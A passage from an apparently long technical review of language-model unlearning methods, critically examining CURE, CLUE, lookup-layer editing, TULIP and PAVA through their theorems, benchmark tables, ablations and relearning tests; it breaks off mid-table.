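The original model's distance from the retrained one before any unlearning would also be a useful baseline. The E2URec tables leave that entry blank, but they include a version trained without the forgetting loss, which scored 2.62 on MovieLens and 1.25 on GoodReads. So with T5-base, a model not trained to forget was already fairly close to E2URec's result. If the same holds for GPT-2 and Llama-2, the gaps between CURE and its competitors are small in absolute terms but cover much of the range that forgetting can affect.

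### Whether fewer conflicts explain the results

Chen, Amiri and colleagues report that CURE reduced the share of severe gradient conflicts by 55% to 76% compared with E2URec. (They name the dataset as MovieLens in the text but as GoodReads in the chart caption.) They count a conflict as severe if the cosine is below −0.02, an angle just over 91°. At that angle, by the condition derived above, an ordinary small step harms one of the losses only if the other loss's weighted gradient is more than 50 times as long. The count is therefore a poor measure of how many steps did any damage.

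Fewer conflicts also don't guarantee a better model. In *Recon*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2023) trained image models on several tasks at once and gave each task its own copy of the layers with the worst conflicts. As a control, they copied randomly selected parameters instead. This cut severe conflicts by 40%, but when they combined random selections with two gradient-adjusting methods, accuracy fell in 10 of 12 comparisons with the unmodified network. Choosing layers by conflict cut severe conflicts by 70% and raised accuracy, so the choice of layers mattered beyond its effect on the number of conflicts.

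Projection on its own barely changed the number of conflicts, both in Shi and colleagues' experiments and in CURE's. This is unsurprising, because projection alters the update and not the gradients that go into it. It can still help a great deal. Xiao and colleagues applied it separately in every module of a language model, without any circuits, while unlearning the biology part of WMDP. They combined a retain loss with SimNPO, a variant of negative preference optimisation that needs no reference model (scores in per cent):

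| Method | WMDP biology | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 64.4 | 59.8 |
| SimNPO with retain loss | 26.1 | 26.7 |
| With projection in every module | 28.7 | 56.4 |
| With a rule for each weight | 28.2 | 57.4 |

The last row uses the forget gradient where the two gradients have the same sign and the retain gradient where their signs differ. The unprojected method was an easy baseline to beat because it had reduced MMLU accuracy almost to chance. But the projected versions kept nearly all the general knowledge with only slightly weaker forgetting, and did so without requiring knowledge of what any component does. Part of CURE's benefit could also come from resolving conflicts between the forget and retain gradients.

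CURE's tests of the loss weights also suggest that much of the trade-off comes from the shared components, where the method has no separation to exploit and relies on projection. In the update rules as written, $\omega_R$ and $\omega_F$ affect only these components. On GoodReads, raising $\omega_R$ from 0.2 to 0.6 increased Llama-2's AUC from 71.3% to 75.3%, while its divergence stayed at 0.91. With GPT-2, AUC rose from 69.1% to 72.9% and divergence from 0.94 to 0.98.

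### What the theorem leaves out

Chen, Amiri and colleagues also state a theorem that, for any sufficiently small learning rate, one CURE step leaves the weighted loss no higher than one ordinary step does. The worked example above is a counterexample for shared components, since the ordinary step lowered the total by $1.25\alpha$ and the projected step by only $1.125\alpha$. However, the proof excludes this case by adding the condition that the two gradients have similar lengths, which CURE achieves by normalising them.

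When the two gradients have equal length and weight, the projected step lowers the total loss more than the ordinary step only because it is longer. For a small step of a given length, following a loss's own gradient lowers that loss the most. The ordinary step would not harm either loss in this case, so normalisation may account for some of the improvement credited to projection. A test with normalisation alone would show how much.

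The proof has a more serious gap in the forget-only group, where it counts the effect of the update on the forget loss and leaves out the retain loss. Suppose a forget-only weight has a forget gradient of 1 and a retain gradient of −0.8, and the loss weights are $\omega_F = 0.4$ and $\omega_R = 0.6$, as in the main experiments. CURE's step lowers the forget loss by $\alpha$ and raises the retain loss by $0.8\alpha$. The weighted total rises by

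$$0.6 \times 0.8\,\alpha - 0.4\,\alpha = 0.08\,\alpha$$

whereas an ordinary step would have lowered it slightly. The retain-only group has the same problem in reverse.

The omission would be harmless if forget-only weights had no effect on retention. But a component can be missing from the retain circuit just because its edges scored too low for the search to select them. Shi and colleagues prove a theorem of the same form, but the omission is valid there because each task has its own copy of the separated layers, which doesn't affect the other tasks' losses, whereas in CURE the forget and retain losses depend on the same set of weights.

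The forget loss has no limit, since predictions can always move further from the original model's. Nothing counteracts it in forget-only components, so placing a component in that group by mistake could badly damage retention.

### How reliable the groups are

Such mistakes are plausible because the forget and retain examples contain the same question about similar users, so the model probably handles both with much the same components. Makou and colleagues found that repeated searches on a single task returned different edges, and the same kind of variation may explain why CURE labels some components forget-only. Splitting the retain set into two random halves and comparing their circuits would show how many components appear in only one circuit by chance.

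Overlap is also a weak way to judge circuits. Hanna and colleagues found that circuits from edge attribution patching could share most of their components with reference circuits and still be less faithful than others with similar overlap. CURE groups components entirely by overlap, and its evaluation covers recommendation quality, forgetting and time, but not faithfulness.

The main experiments have no random control that applies the same three updates to randomly chosen groups of the same sizes. They also lack a relearning test, so the divergence scores measure the model's behavior but not what its weights still contain. The test Deeb and Roger used requires facts that can't be inferred from one another, and one viewing history can help predict another because people with similar tastes watch the same films. But the experiments already include a retrained model, so researchers could give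 it and the unlearned model the same further training on some of the forgotten histories, then check whether the unlearned model recovers the others faster.

Real deletion requests also arrive over months or years, whereas CURE handled one large batch. *ERASE* (2026), a benchmark for unlearning in recommenders, reports that methods designed for graph-based models often broke down after many requests. *Preserving Utility in Continual LLM Unlearning via Orthogonal Projections* (2026) uses projection to keep each new request from undoing earlier ones. CURE's projection uses only the current forget set and the retained examples, so it does not protect earlier deletions in this way.

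### What the circuits explain about an edit

Chen, Amiri and colleagues present CURE as a transparent alternative to unlearning methods that treat the model as a black box. They compare the modules CURE changes with those changed by ROME, which edits early layers, and WISE, which edits late ones. CURE's circuits run from the input to the logits. In one example, they report that MLP layers 8, 9 and 11 mainly "attend" to films of the same genre as the target film, such as *GoldenEye* and *Congo*.

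The wording is puzzling, because only attention heads attend to other positions. Presumably these layers respond strongly at the positions of those titles, or the titles strongly affect what the layers contribute to the answer. Either would be a reasonable clue to what the layers do. The researchers could test the label by ablating the three layers and checking whether predictions worsen more for films of that genre than for other films. Without such a test, the label is no better supported than the attention-based labels that failed in Xu's experiments.

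If the label is right and the layers process a film's genre, they would be useful for every user who likes that genre. Changing them to erase one person's history could make other people's recommendations worse, so the example fits a shared component better than a forget-only one.

CURE records which modules it changed and which loss drove each change, and an auditor could check that record against the edited weights. But nobody uses the explanation to make decisions, because CURE groups the modules automatically by the overlap between circuits. In SHIFT, by contrast, people decided what to remove by interpreting the features.

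## Unlearning by treating circuits as logical formulas

CURE treats a component as shared if it appears in both the forget circuit and the retain circuit. This can lead it to update components that don't need to change. Suppose a model needs components A and B together to answer questions about hacking, and needs B and C to judge whether a review is favourable. B is in both circuits, so CURE would update it with both losses. But removing A is enough to stop the hacking answers, so B doesn't need to be updated.

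Chen and colleagues released CLUE, a method for finding such cases, in September 2025 and presented it at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026. The method converts the two circuits into one logical formula, then uses a solver to determine which components have to change.

### From circuits to clauses

The method uses Edge Pruning to find a forget circuit and a retain circuit. It searches by both noising and denoising, so it can label the gates in each circuit as AND, OR or ADDER.

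An ADDER gate has no exact equivalent in on-off logic, because each input contributes part of the effect. CLUE therefore treats ADDER gates as OR gates in the forget circuit, where an edit has to change every input to remove the whole effect, and as AND gates in the retain circuit, where it has to keep every input to preserve the whole effect.

Each component then becomes a variable with the value 1 if the edit should keep it and 0 if the edit should change it. A standard procedure, the Tseitin transformation, rewrites each gate as a set of clauses. With $\neg$ for "not", $\lor$ for "or" and $\land$ for "and", the two rules are:

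$$X = A \text{ AND } B:\quad (A \lor \neg X)\land(B \lor \neg X)\land(X \lor \neg A \lor \neg B)$$
$$X = A \text{ OR } B:\quad (\neg A \lor X)\land(\neg B \lor X)\land(\neg X \lor A \lor B)$$

Every clause must be true. The clause $(A \lor \neg X)$, for example, means that if $X$ is 1 then $A$ must be 1 too. If $\Phi_f$ and $\Phi_r$ are the clauses for the forget and retain circuits, the complete formula is

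$$\Phi = \Phi_f \land \Phi_r \land \neg\,\text{out}_f \land \text{out}_r$$

The last two terms require the forget circuit's output to be 0 and the retain circuit's output to be 1. A satisfiability solver then searches for values that make the whole formula true. When the values it tries lead to a contradiction, it adds a clause that rules out that combination. If no set of values works, CLUE looks for the solution with the fewest contradictory components, which are called conflict components.

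### Three small cases

If a forget circuit is $\text{out}_f = A \text{ OR } B$ and a retain circuit is $\text{out}_r = B \text{ AND } C$, the two circuits conflict over B. With $\text{out}_f = 0$, the clauses $(\neg A \lor \text{out}_f)$ and $(\neg B \lor \text{out}_f)$ are true only if $A = 0$ and $B = 0$. With $\text{out}_r = 1$, the clauses $(B \lor \neg\,\text{out}_r)$ and $(C \lor \neg\,\text{out}_r)$ are true only if $B = 1$ and $C = 1$. A should therefore change and C should stay, but B is a conflict component because it would have to be both 0 and 1.

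Now let the forget circuit be $A \text{ AND } B$, with the same retain circuit. The retain clauses again give $B = 1$ and $C = 1$. The forget clause $(\neg A \lor \neg B \lor \text{out}_f)$ now requires only one of A and B to be 0. Since B is 1, A must be 0. The formula has exactly one solution, so the clauses do not conflict.

Chen and colleagues give another example, in which the forget circuit is $A \text{ AND } B$ and the retain circuit is $A \text{ OR } B$. Changing either component disables the first circuit, and keeping the other preserves the second:

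| Forget circuit | Retain circuit | In both circuits | Solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| A OR B | B AND C | B | Change A, keep C, B in conflict |
| A AND B | B AND C | B | Change A, keep B and C |
| A AND B | A OR B | A and B | Change either one, keep the other |

The solver's choice between A and B in the last row is arbitrary, so a component labelled "forget" doesn't necessarily contain more of the unwanted knowledge than one labelled "retain". If only A in an AND gate is changed and B still works, someone can bring the old behaviour back by restoring A through further training.

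### When the formula adds little to overlap

The formula can also indicate a conflict where none exists. Suppose A sends information about hacking to a later component D, C sends information about sentiment to D, and D passes both to the output. Changing A would be enough to unlearn hacking. But the formula gives each component a single value, whatever signal it carries, so the forget clauses require $D = 0$ and the retain clauses require $D = 1$. CLUE would mark D as a conflict component and retrain it.

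ADDER gates cause a broader problem. If every gate in both circuits is an ADDER, the forget circuit becomes a chain of OR gates whose components must all be 0, and the retain circuit becomes a chain of AND gates whose components must all be 1. The conflict components are then exactly those in both circuits, which is CURE's rule. Real circuits may be close to this case, because Edge Pruning is a form of mask learning, and mask learning found mainly ADDER edges in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, an earlier paper from the same group.

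### Training in two stages

CLUE first trains the forget components on the forget loss alone for one epoch (one pass through the data). It then trains the conflict components for five epochs on the equally weighted sum of the forget and retain losses. All other components stay frozen, including the retain components, which CURE would train on the retain loss. Unlike CURE, CLUE does not project the gradients of the two losses.

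For the forget loss, Chen and colleagues chose preference optimisation (PO), which trains the model to refuse. Unlike CURE's forget loss, this loss has a lower limit, so the first stage can't push the weights in one direction indefinitely.

### Results against other ways of choosing weights

The experiments cover three forget sets: the cybersecurity and biology parts of WMDP, with Zephyr-7B, and PKU-SafeRLHF, a collection of harmful requests and answers, with Llama-2 7B. Chen and colleagues paired each with four narrow retain tasks:

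- Winogrande: work out what a pronoun or blank refers to.
- SST-2: judge whether a phrase from a review is positive or negative.
- RTE: decide whether one sentence follows from another.
- Bool: evaluate expressions such as "(True AND True) OR False".

They compared CLUE with four other methods for selecting weights. The strongest was WAGLE. Jia, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *WAGLE*, score each weight $\theta_i$ by

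$$S_i \propto \theta_i\, g_{F,i} - \frac{1}{\gamma}\, g_{R,i}\, g_{F,i}$$

where $g_{F,i}$ and $g_{R,i}$ are the gradients of the forget and retain losses for that weight, and $\gamma$ is a setting. The first term estimates how much the forget loss would change if the weight were scaled up or down, and the second accounts for the effect on the retain loss. WAGLE updates the weights whose scores are largest in absolute value. A weight with large gradients for both losses can score highly, and WAGLE gives it the same update as the others.

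The other three methods come from related problems. MEMIT edits many facts at once and locates them by causal tracing. DEPN looks for neurons that leak private data by adding up gradients as a neuron's activation rises from zero to its normal value. PCGU was built to reduce social bias and compares gradients on pairs of sentences that differ in one respect, such as gender. Neither DEPN nor PCGU was designed for hazardous knowledge, so WAGLE is the fairest comparison.

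The table shows results on WMDP cybersecurity in per cent, averaged over the four retain tasks. "General" is the mean of twelve scores from standard tests, including MMLU, school science questions and common-sense reasoning.

| Method | Parameters changed | Forget accuracy | Retain accuracy | General |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | – | 44.5 | 67.9 | 62.4 |
| CLUE | 58.2 | 27.6 | 79.8 | 42.9 |
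| WAGLE | 90.0 | 29.6 | 64.1 | 40.7 |
| DEPN | 78.8 | 29.4 | 60.9 | 40.6 |
| MEMIT | 76.3 | 32.3 | 52.2 | 37.9 |
| PCGU | 86.8 | 32.3 | 55.2 | 37.4 |
| PO on all weights | 100 | 31.9 | 49.7 | 37.0 |
| Gradient ascent on all weights | 100 | 34.5 | 14.9 | 33.4 |

(Chen and colleagues list the original model's 44.5% as one minus accuracy. It appears to be accuracy itself, since Jia and colleagues measured 44.0% for the same model.)

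CLUE had the highest retain and general accuracy in all twelve pairings of a forget set with a retain task, and forgot the most in ten of them. WAGLE forgot slightly more on cybersecurity with Winogrande, and PO applied to all weights forgot slightly more on biology with RTE. CLUE also changed the fewest parameters, between 55% and 58% depending on the forget set.

A membership inference test, which estimates whether a text was in the training data, gave a similar ranking of the methods that select weights. On cybersecurity, CLUE scored 0.77 to 0.79 and the other four scored 0.61 to 0.69, where a higher score means better forgetting. Gradient ascent scored above 0.92 but left the model barely able to do other tasks, so a high score can reflect damage to the model as well as forgetting.

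### How much general ability was lost

CLUE's lead over the other methods is much smaller than the general accuracy they all lost. On cybersecurity, CLUE's average general accuracy fell from 62.4% to between 38.8% and 45.8%, depending on the retain task. WAGLE's average was about two points lower than CLUE's. Guessing earns points on most of these tests, so even the model ruined by gradient ascent scored 33.4%. CLUE's model lost well over half of its original accuracy above that level.

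The rise in retain accuracy isn't evidence of preserved ability either. With Winogrande as the retain task, CLUE's retain accuracy was 99.2%, up from 72.9% in the original model, but the second stage of training uses the ordinary training loss on Winogrande examples, so it teaches the task. Even that improvement seems narrow. On the version of Winogrande in the general tests, the same model scored 61.0%, lower than the 66.2% scored by the CLUE model trained on SST-2 instead. The model may therefore have learned the format or the particular examples used in training, rather than become better at resolving pronouns.

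Results from other papers put the damage in perspective. All the models below started as Zephyr-7B. For the original model and RMU, the table uses the scores that *Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning* (2026) takes from the published RMU model (all in per cent):

| Method | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 44.0 | 58.1 |
| RMU | 28.2 | 57.1 |
| WAGLE with gradient ascent and a retain loss, in its own paper | 30.4 | 55.3 |
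| WAGLE with NPO, in its own paper | 29.2 | 50.3 |
| WAGLE in the CLUE paper, RTE retained | 31.5 | 37.8 |
| CLUE, RTE retained | 25.6 | 40.7 |
| CLUE, Winogrande retained | 30.3 | 41.0 |
| CLUE, Bool retained | 27.6 | 37.1 |
| CLUE, SST-2 retained | 26.7 | 23.9 |

RMU, which does not identify circuits, produced about as much forgetting as CLUE but lowered the MMLU score by only one point. CLUE lowered it by at least 17 points, and to the level of guessing when SST-2 was the retain task. CLUE's forgetting was less complete on biology, where its models still answered 38% to 41% of questions correctly with three of the four retain tasks, compared with 31.2% for RMU in tests by Li and colleagues. Chen and colleagues did not include RMU in their comparison. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) has since used a projection method to improve on RMU's WMDP scores, with a slightly higher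 MMLU score.

WAGLE kept 55.3% on MMLU in its own paper but no more than 37.8% in the CLUE paper, which suggests that the experimental set-up caused much of the damage. One likely reason is the forget loss. Jia and colleagues avoided PO on WMDP because its forget set is plain text, and training a model to refuse plain text makes it forget unrelated knowledge. Another likely reason is the retain data, since examples of a single narrow task do little to protect the model's other knowledge.

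Chen and colleagues tested the second explanation by drawing between one and ten retain tasks from a pool of twelve. As the number of tasks grew, general accuracy rose and forgetting weakened. With seven tasks, general accuracy passed the level reached with MMLU itself as the retain set. When both methods used MMLU, CLUE produced more forgetting than WAGLE and kept nearly the same general ability, so CLUE's advantage in utility mostly disappeared with broad retain data.

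### What the ablations test

Chen and colleagues changed one part of CLUE at a time, with cybersecurity as the forget set and SST-2 as the retain task. The numbers are losses in percentage points compared with the full method:

| Change | Forgetting | Retain accuracy | General |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skip the first stage | 4.5 | 0.7 | 1.1 |
| Train all parameters in the second stage | 0.5 | 26.4 | 5.3 |
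| Swap the two stages | 2.4 | 19.2 | 1.9 |
| Use gradient ascent in both stages | 2.1 | 52.9 | 2.6 |
| Use NPO in both stages | 0.9 | 9.3 | 0.7 |

Training all parameters in the second stage reduced the model's accuracy on the retain task by a quarter, which is good evidence that restricting the update helped. But the test compared the selected components with the whole model, not with a random group of the same size. In *Navigating by Old Maps*, a later paper from the same group, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) question whether a circuit found before training can guide the training at all.

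Swapping the stages, so that the forget components were trained last with no retain loss afterwards, lowered retain accuracy by 19.2 points. This is a reason to doubt the labels, because forget components are supposed to have little effect on the retain task, so the order should hardly matter. In the normal order, the second stage presumably repairs damage done by the first.

None of these ablations replaces the solver's labels with labels from simple overlap. That comparison would show what the logical formula contributes, and it would need no new method because both circuits are already available.

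### Most of the edited components are in conflict

Chen and colleagues also counted the components in each group before unlearning, then searched for new circuits and counted again. For cybersecurity, as a percentage of all components:

| Retain task | Forget, before | Conflict, before | Forget, after | Conflict, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winogrande | 15.7 | 32.3 | 19.5 | 29.5 |
| SST-2 | 3.7 | 44.2 | 8.6 | 28.0 |
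| RTE | 5.0 | 43.1 | 11.9 | 34.7 |
| Bool | 3.9 | 44.1 | 18.9 | 16.3 |

On SST-2, RTE and Bool, about nine in ten of the components that CLUE edits are in conflict. CLUE therefore trains most components with the same sum of two losses as ordinary unlearning, and the separation that motivates the method applies only to the rest.

Before unlearning, the forget and conflict columns add up to about 48% whichever task is retained. If AND gates often let CLUE leave components unedited, as in the second case above, the total would probably vary with the retain task. The steady total suggests that CLUE edits nearly the whole forget circuit, and that the retain task determines how the circuit is divided between the two columns. The figures for biology are almost identical to those for cybersecurity, with 15.6% and 32.3% when Winogrande is retained. This may only mean that both searches aimed for circuits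 of the same size. It would also fit Bair and colleagues' finding that, in small Llama models, all three WMDP subjects depended on heads that seem to handle the multiple-choice format.

Chen and colleagues took the fall in conflict components after unlearning as a sign that training had separated the two circuits. However, they ran the second search on a model that had learned to refuse. Its forget circuit describes how the new model responds to those questions, which may have little to do with where the old knowledge was. For the same reason, a rising share of forget components is hard to interpret as progress. They did not run a relearning test.

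### Denser circuits forget better

To see how circuit quality affects unlearning, Chen and colleagues varied the share of edges the circuit kept. On all three forget sets, denser circuits reproduced the model's output more closely and led to more forgetting. In their conference slides, the best range is at a sparsity of 0.7, which could mean keeping either 30% or 70% of the edges because the paper defines sparsity in two opposite ways. By contrast, *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* reports circuits in CodeLlama-13B that matched the full model on Bool-style expressions with 0.04% of its edges.

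Targeting a denser circuit may improve forgetting because it includes backups that a sparse one leaves out. If so, the smallest faithful circuit is the wrong target for unlearning, as the OR gate already suggests. But training a denser circuit also changes more of the model, which could explain the result by itself. When Chen and colleagues increased the share of modified parameters from 10% to 90%, forgetting improved for both CLUE and the other methods. Comparing circuits of different density while editing the same number of parameters would separate the two explanations.

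Large circuits also weaken the case that CLUE makes unlearning easier to understand. In principle, an auditor could explain a component's label of 0 by tracing the clauses that forced it and checking each gate by ablation, while CURE's overlap rule offers nothing comparable. But with about half of all components edited, and conflict components in nearly every MLP layer, the trace would run through most of the network. The clauses also describe only which components depend on which others, so the auditor would still not know what any component computes.

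## Choosing which stage of fact recall to change

CURE and CLUE choose components by the circuits they belong to, regardless of what each component computes. For factual knowledge, researchers have proposed choosing components by the stage of recall they carry out. Language models seem to recall a fact by first looking up many things about the subject, then extracting the one needed to answer the prompt. If that is right, changing the lookup stage should remove a fact however someone asks for it, while changing the extraction stage may block only one way of reaching it.

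### Lookup and extraction

*Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) studies prompts such as "Beats Music is owned by", which the model completes with "Apple". It uses a GPT-2 model with 1.5 billion parameters and GPT-J, which has 6 billion.

Researchers examined what information about the subject is present at its last token by converting the residual stream there into scores over the vocabulary. For "Iron Man", the top tokens included "Marvel", "armor" and "Stark". They then measured the share of the top 50 tokens that appear in Wikipedia passages about the subject, excluding common words. This share rose through the layers to nearly 50%. Zeroing the outputs of ten consecutive early MLP layers at that position lowered the share by about 88%, while doing the same to attention layers lowered it by less than 30%. The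 early MLP layers therefore seem to retrieve most of the information about the subject.

Extraction happens later, at the last token of the prompt. Blocking that position from attending to the subject in the middle and upper layers cut the probability of the right answer by up to 60%. On 68.2% of prompts, the output of at least one attention layer at this position had the final answer as its top token, compared with 31.3% for MLP layers. That answer ranked about 1,000th on average in the subject's representation, so the attention layers were selecting it from many candidates. They also depended on the lookup, since extraction became up to 50% less frequent when they received an early version of the subject's representation.

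The interpretability team at Google DeepMind narrowed the problem to which sport an athlete plays. For prompts about an athlete's sport, *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) distinguishes three types of attention head. Subject heads attend to the athlete and promote facts about that person, including irrelevant ones. Relation heads attend to the words about sport and promote sports without favouring the right one. Mixed heads do both. The contributions of all these heads add up. In an invented example, subject heads add 2 to the logits of "basketball" and "Chicago", and relation heads add 2 to those of "basketball", "football" and "tennis", so "basketball" receives the largest total, 4.

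The two stages partly overlap. Geva and colleagues found that an attention head's own weights linked the subject to the answer in 30.2% of the extractions they examined in GPT-2 and 39.3% in GPT-J. An edit to the early MLP layers would leave those links in place.

### Why output tracing may favour extraction

In *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024), Guo, Syed and colleagues used the two-stage account to choose which weights to train, limiting training to the MLP layers that do the lookup. The paper appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2025.

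The term "output tracing" covers methods that score components only by their effect on the model's output, such as causal tracing, attribution patching and ACDC. A few extraction components write the answer for every athlete, so they score highly. Lookup is spread over several MLP layers, each with a smaller effect, so a method that can select only a fixed number of parameters will tend to choose extraction components. After extraction is edited, the athlete's representation still contains "basketball", and a differently worded question may reach it through other components. Further training can also repair the extraction.

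CURE and CLUE also use output tracing to find circuits, though a circuit that runs from the input to the logits should contain at least some lookup components.

The evidence for this bias is stronger for attribution patching than for causal tracing. Attribution patching favoured late MLP layers in all three models that Guo and colleagues studied, but causal tracing selected some early lookup layers, especially in Gemma-2-9B. In a breakdown for 16 facts, attribution patching selected 60% of the parameters in the extraction MLP layers and 9% of those in the lookup layers, while causal tracing selected 30% and 36%.

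### Finding the lookup layers

For sports facts, Guo and colleagues used a dataset of 1,567 basketball, baseball and football players. They trained a linear probe on the model's activations after each layer to predict the player's sport. The probes' accuracy rose sharply in layers 2 to 7 of Gemma-7B and layers 2 to 8 of Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B, so the researchers chose the MLP layers in those ranges. Some attention heads after layer 2 also affected how the activations represented the sport. The researchers left these heads out because earlier studies had attributed lookup mainly to MLP layers.

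This probe does not work for CounterFact, a collection of facts about many subjects, because the answers don't fall into a few categories. The researchers instead used path patching twice. They first found the heads and MLP layers that directly change the logit difference between the right answer and a wrong one, and treated these as the extraction components. They then patched the paths from each MLP layer into those components and selected the layers that changed the logit difference by more than 0.02. The second step still measures a layer's effect on the output, but only the part that passes through the extraction components.

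Both procedures need human judgement, for example about where a rise in accuracy starts, and someone has to repeat them for each model and kind of fact. The target is also large, since the lookup layers for 16 CounterFact facts held 1.13 billion parameters.

### Rewording the question

Most of the experiments replaced facts instead of erasing them. Guo and colleagues gave 16 or 64 athletes one of the other two sports, or gave 16 or 64 CounterFact facts a false answer. The loss had three parts:

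$$L = \lambda_1 L_{\text{new answers}} + \lambda_2 L_{\text{other facts}} + \lambda_3 L_{\text{general text}}$$

The researchers set the same parameter budget for output tracing, lookup and randomly chosen components. As further baselines, they trained random MLP layers, all MLP layers or the whole model. They tuned the learning rate separately only for lookup, causal tracing and the whole model. They reused one of those learning rates for each of the other choices, which may have put those choices at a disadvantage.

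On the original wording of the prompts, which the loss trains directly, the methods did about equally well at replacing facts. The differences appeared when the questions became multiple-choice. One experiment did erase facts, by making the model less likely to answer "basketball" for every basketball player. The table shows how often the model still gave the right answer, in per cent:

| Weights trained | Basketball, original wording | Basketball, multiple choice | Other athletes | MMLU |
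|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup MLP layers | 0.2 | 11.0 | 99.5 | 61.3 |
| Attribution patching | 0.0 | 76.7 | 100.0 | 60.2 |
| Causal tracing | 20.1 | 84.9 | 99.8 | 61.1 |
| Random components | 95.2 | 82.2 | 98.0 | 61.2 |
| All MLP layers | 0.0 | 27.9 | 99.4 | 60.6 |
| Whole model | 0.0 | 19.6 | 98.5 | 59.5 |

Attribution patching failed just as the argument predicts. The model never gave the right sport on the original prompts, but chose it in more than three-quarters of the multiple-choice questions.

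The advantage of lookup over training all MLP layers or the whole model is less clear. The questions had four options, so random guessing would score about 25%, and both of these baselines came closer to that than lookup did. The correct answer for every forgotten athlete was also "basketball", so a model could score below 25% just by avoiding that answer. Training random components caused almost no forgetting on the original wording, which makes it a poor control here. MMLU scores differed by less than two points.

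When the researchers changed every player of one sport to golf, most choices of weights did about equally well. Editing individual athletes is a better test because their sports differ. In that experiment, the model gave its new answers on multiple-choice questions more often after lookup edits than after other edits, a lead of more than 40%.

On CounterFact, lookup edits carried over best to multiple-choice questions and disturbed similar facts least. They also did best on paraphrases, except when the researchers edited 64 facts in four batches. In that case, edits to random components did better.

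### Probes and relearning

Guo and colleagues also trained probes on athletes whose facts they had not edited, then applied them to the edited athletes. After edits guided by output tracing, the probes still decoded the original sport from early layers, with a peak accuracy of almost 100%. After lookup edits, the probes decoded the original sport least often and the new one earliest. In Gemma-2-9B, however, training the whole model, all MLP layers or random MLP layers gave competitive results.

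The probes confirm that the edits changed the intended stage, but they don't independently show that the knowledge is gone. An edit to late layers cannot change the activations in earlier ones, so probes on the earlier layers were bound to find the old sport. The researchers had also chosen the lookup layers for sports based on where probes begin to work.

Guo and colleagues tested relearning with Deeb and Roger's method, retraining the edited model on the true answers for half of the forgotten athletes and testing it on the other half. Retraining recovered as much as 63% of the forgotten information after edits guided by causal tracing, and about 20% after lookup edits. But the baselines that trained the whole model, all MLP layers, random MLP layers or random components were competitive with lookup edits, so the result is better evidence against causal tracing than for lookup.

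The test was also small, with at most 32 athletes in the held-out half. If the 20% is an accuracy, it is lower than the one third expected from guessing among three sports, so the model may still have been repeating its false answers, which is different from having no information about the athletes.

Relearning did not separate the methods on the other tasks. When all the forgotten athletes played the same sport, every edited model recovered fully, because half of the answers reveal the rest. On CounterFact, no model relearned more than 7%. The retraining lasted only 20 steps, and a stronger attack might have recovered more. An attack that trained extra input embeddings without changing the weights also recovered little in most cases. On sports facts in Gemma-2-9B, it restored accuracy to over 60% after output tracing and to less than 40% after lookup edits, but accuracy also stayed below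 40% after unlearning that trained all MLP layers or the whole model.

### Facts stored in more than one place

The lookup layers may differ between models. Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, ran causal tracing on 17 models. Early MLP layers mattered most in GPT and Llama models, but early attention layers mattered more in Qwen models and in a DeepSeek model built on Qwen. The tracing corrupted the subject with random noise, which Zhang and Nanda found can distort how later heads behave. Replacing the attention layers' restored activations with corrupted ones barely reduced the effect, but zeroing the outputs of several layers at once did support the finding.

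A model can also look up a fact late. Nief, Reber and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Weight Grafting*, fine-tuned models on invented facts about which actors appeared together in a film. They ran the original model but switched to the fine-tuned weights at chosen tokens. Switching at the first actor's name and the last token of the prompt recovered nearly all of the new knowledge, while switching everywhere except those positions recovered almost none. In some cases, switching at just one of the two positions was enough. At the last token, the new fact came mainly from the attention output matrices and the MLP layers near the end of the model.

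An edit to early MLP layers would miss that second source. It was stronger in Gemma and Llama, the families that Guo and colleagues edited, than in GPT-2 XL and Pythia. Much of the early evidence for the two-stage account came from GPT-2, GPT-J and Pythia. But Nief and colleagues studied facts from fine-tuning, which models may store differently from facts learned in pretraining. *AI Engram* (2026) also reports a role for attention in fine-tuned facts. On TOFU, changing only the query, key and MLP gate matrices of a small Llama model worked as well as changing every layer, and leaving those matrices unchanged nearly eliminated the unlearning.

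In *TULIP*, Kim, Shen and colleagues (2026) divide recall at a later point, between forming an answer and reading it out. They fine-tuned one model on all of TOFU and another on the retain set alone. When they copied the first model's hidden state at the last token into the second, the second model's accuracy on the tokens of the forget-set answers rose from 61% to 100%. Its remaining layers could therefore read out answers it had never learned. The earliest layer at which copying worked varied widely between tokens.

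Their unlearning method therefore selects a layer for each token. It finds the earliest layer from which the answer remains the model's top prediction, and trains the hidden state there to be perpendicular to the direction that promotes that answer. The gradient reaches all the earlier layers, so the method can be used without choosing between lookup and extraction.

The new method left Zephyr-7B with 37.0% accuracy on WMDP biology and 52.8% on MMLU, compared with 45.2% and 51.2% for the paper's run of RMU. But RMU beat both of the new method's scores in Li and colleagues' tests of the same model, so the new method's lead depends on a weak baseline. On TOFU, rounding the unlearned model's weights to four bits cut its forgetting score from 0.89 to 0.30 (1 is best).

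### Forgetting a face

In *Where Identity Lives*, Ko, Jang and colleagues tested a similar idea in August 2026 on multimodal models, which take images as well as text. They fine-tuned the models on photographs of invented people and facts about them. For causal tracing, they asked a question such as "Where does this person live?" with the photograph swapped for someone else's, then restored one component's original activations.

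In LLaVA-1.5-7B, restoring MLP layers had the largest effect at the image tokens, in layers 7 to 12. When the question used a name instead, the effect peaked at the name, in layers 0 to 5. Attention mattered most at the last token, in middle and late layers. This matches the division between lookup and extraction in text models.

Causal tracing cannot show whether a layer stores a fact or passes it on, so Ko and colleagues also copied weights from the fine-tuned model into the model from before fine-tuning. Copying only the MLP weights recovered 79% of what copying both MLP and attention weights recovered, and copying only the attention weights recovered 58%. MLP layers therefore store more of the facts than attention does, but attention also stores a substantial share, and the two shares partly overlap.

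Their method, PAVA, ranks the MLP layers by their causal tracing effect at the image tokens and trains only the top quarter. It uses negative preference optimisation to make the model forget a person, and a second loss to preserve its answers about visible details such as hair colour and clothing. It needs no retain set. To test the choice of layers, they left out the second loss and trained different parts of Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The table shows the percentage of answers that contained a correct fact:

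| Weights trained | Forgotten people | Other people |
|---|---|---|
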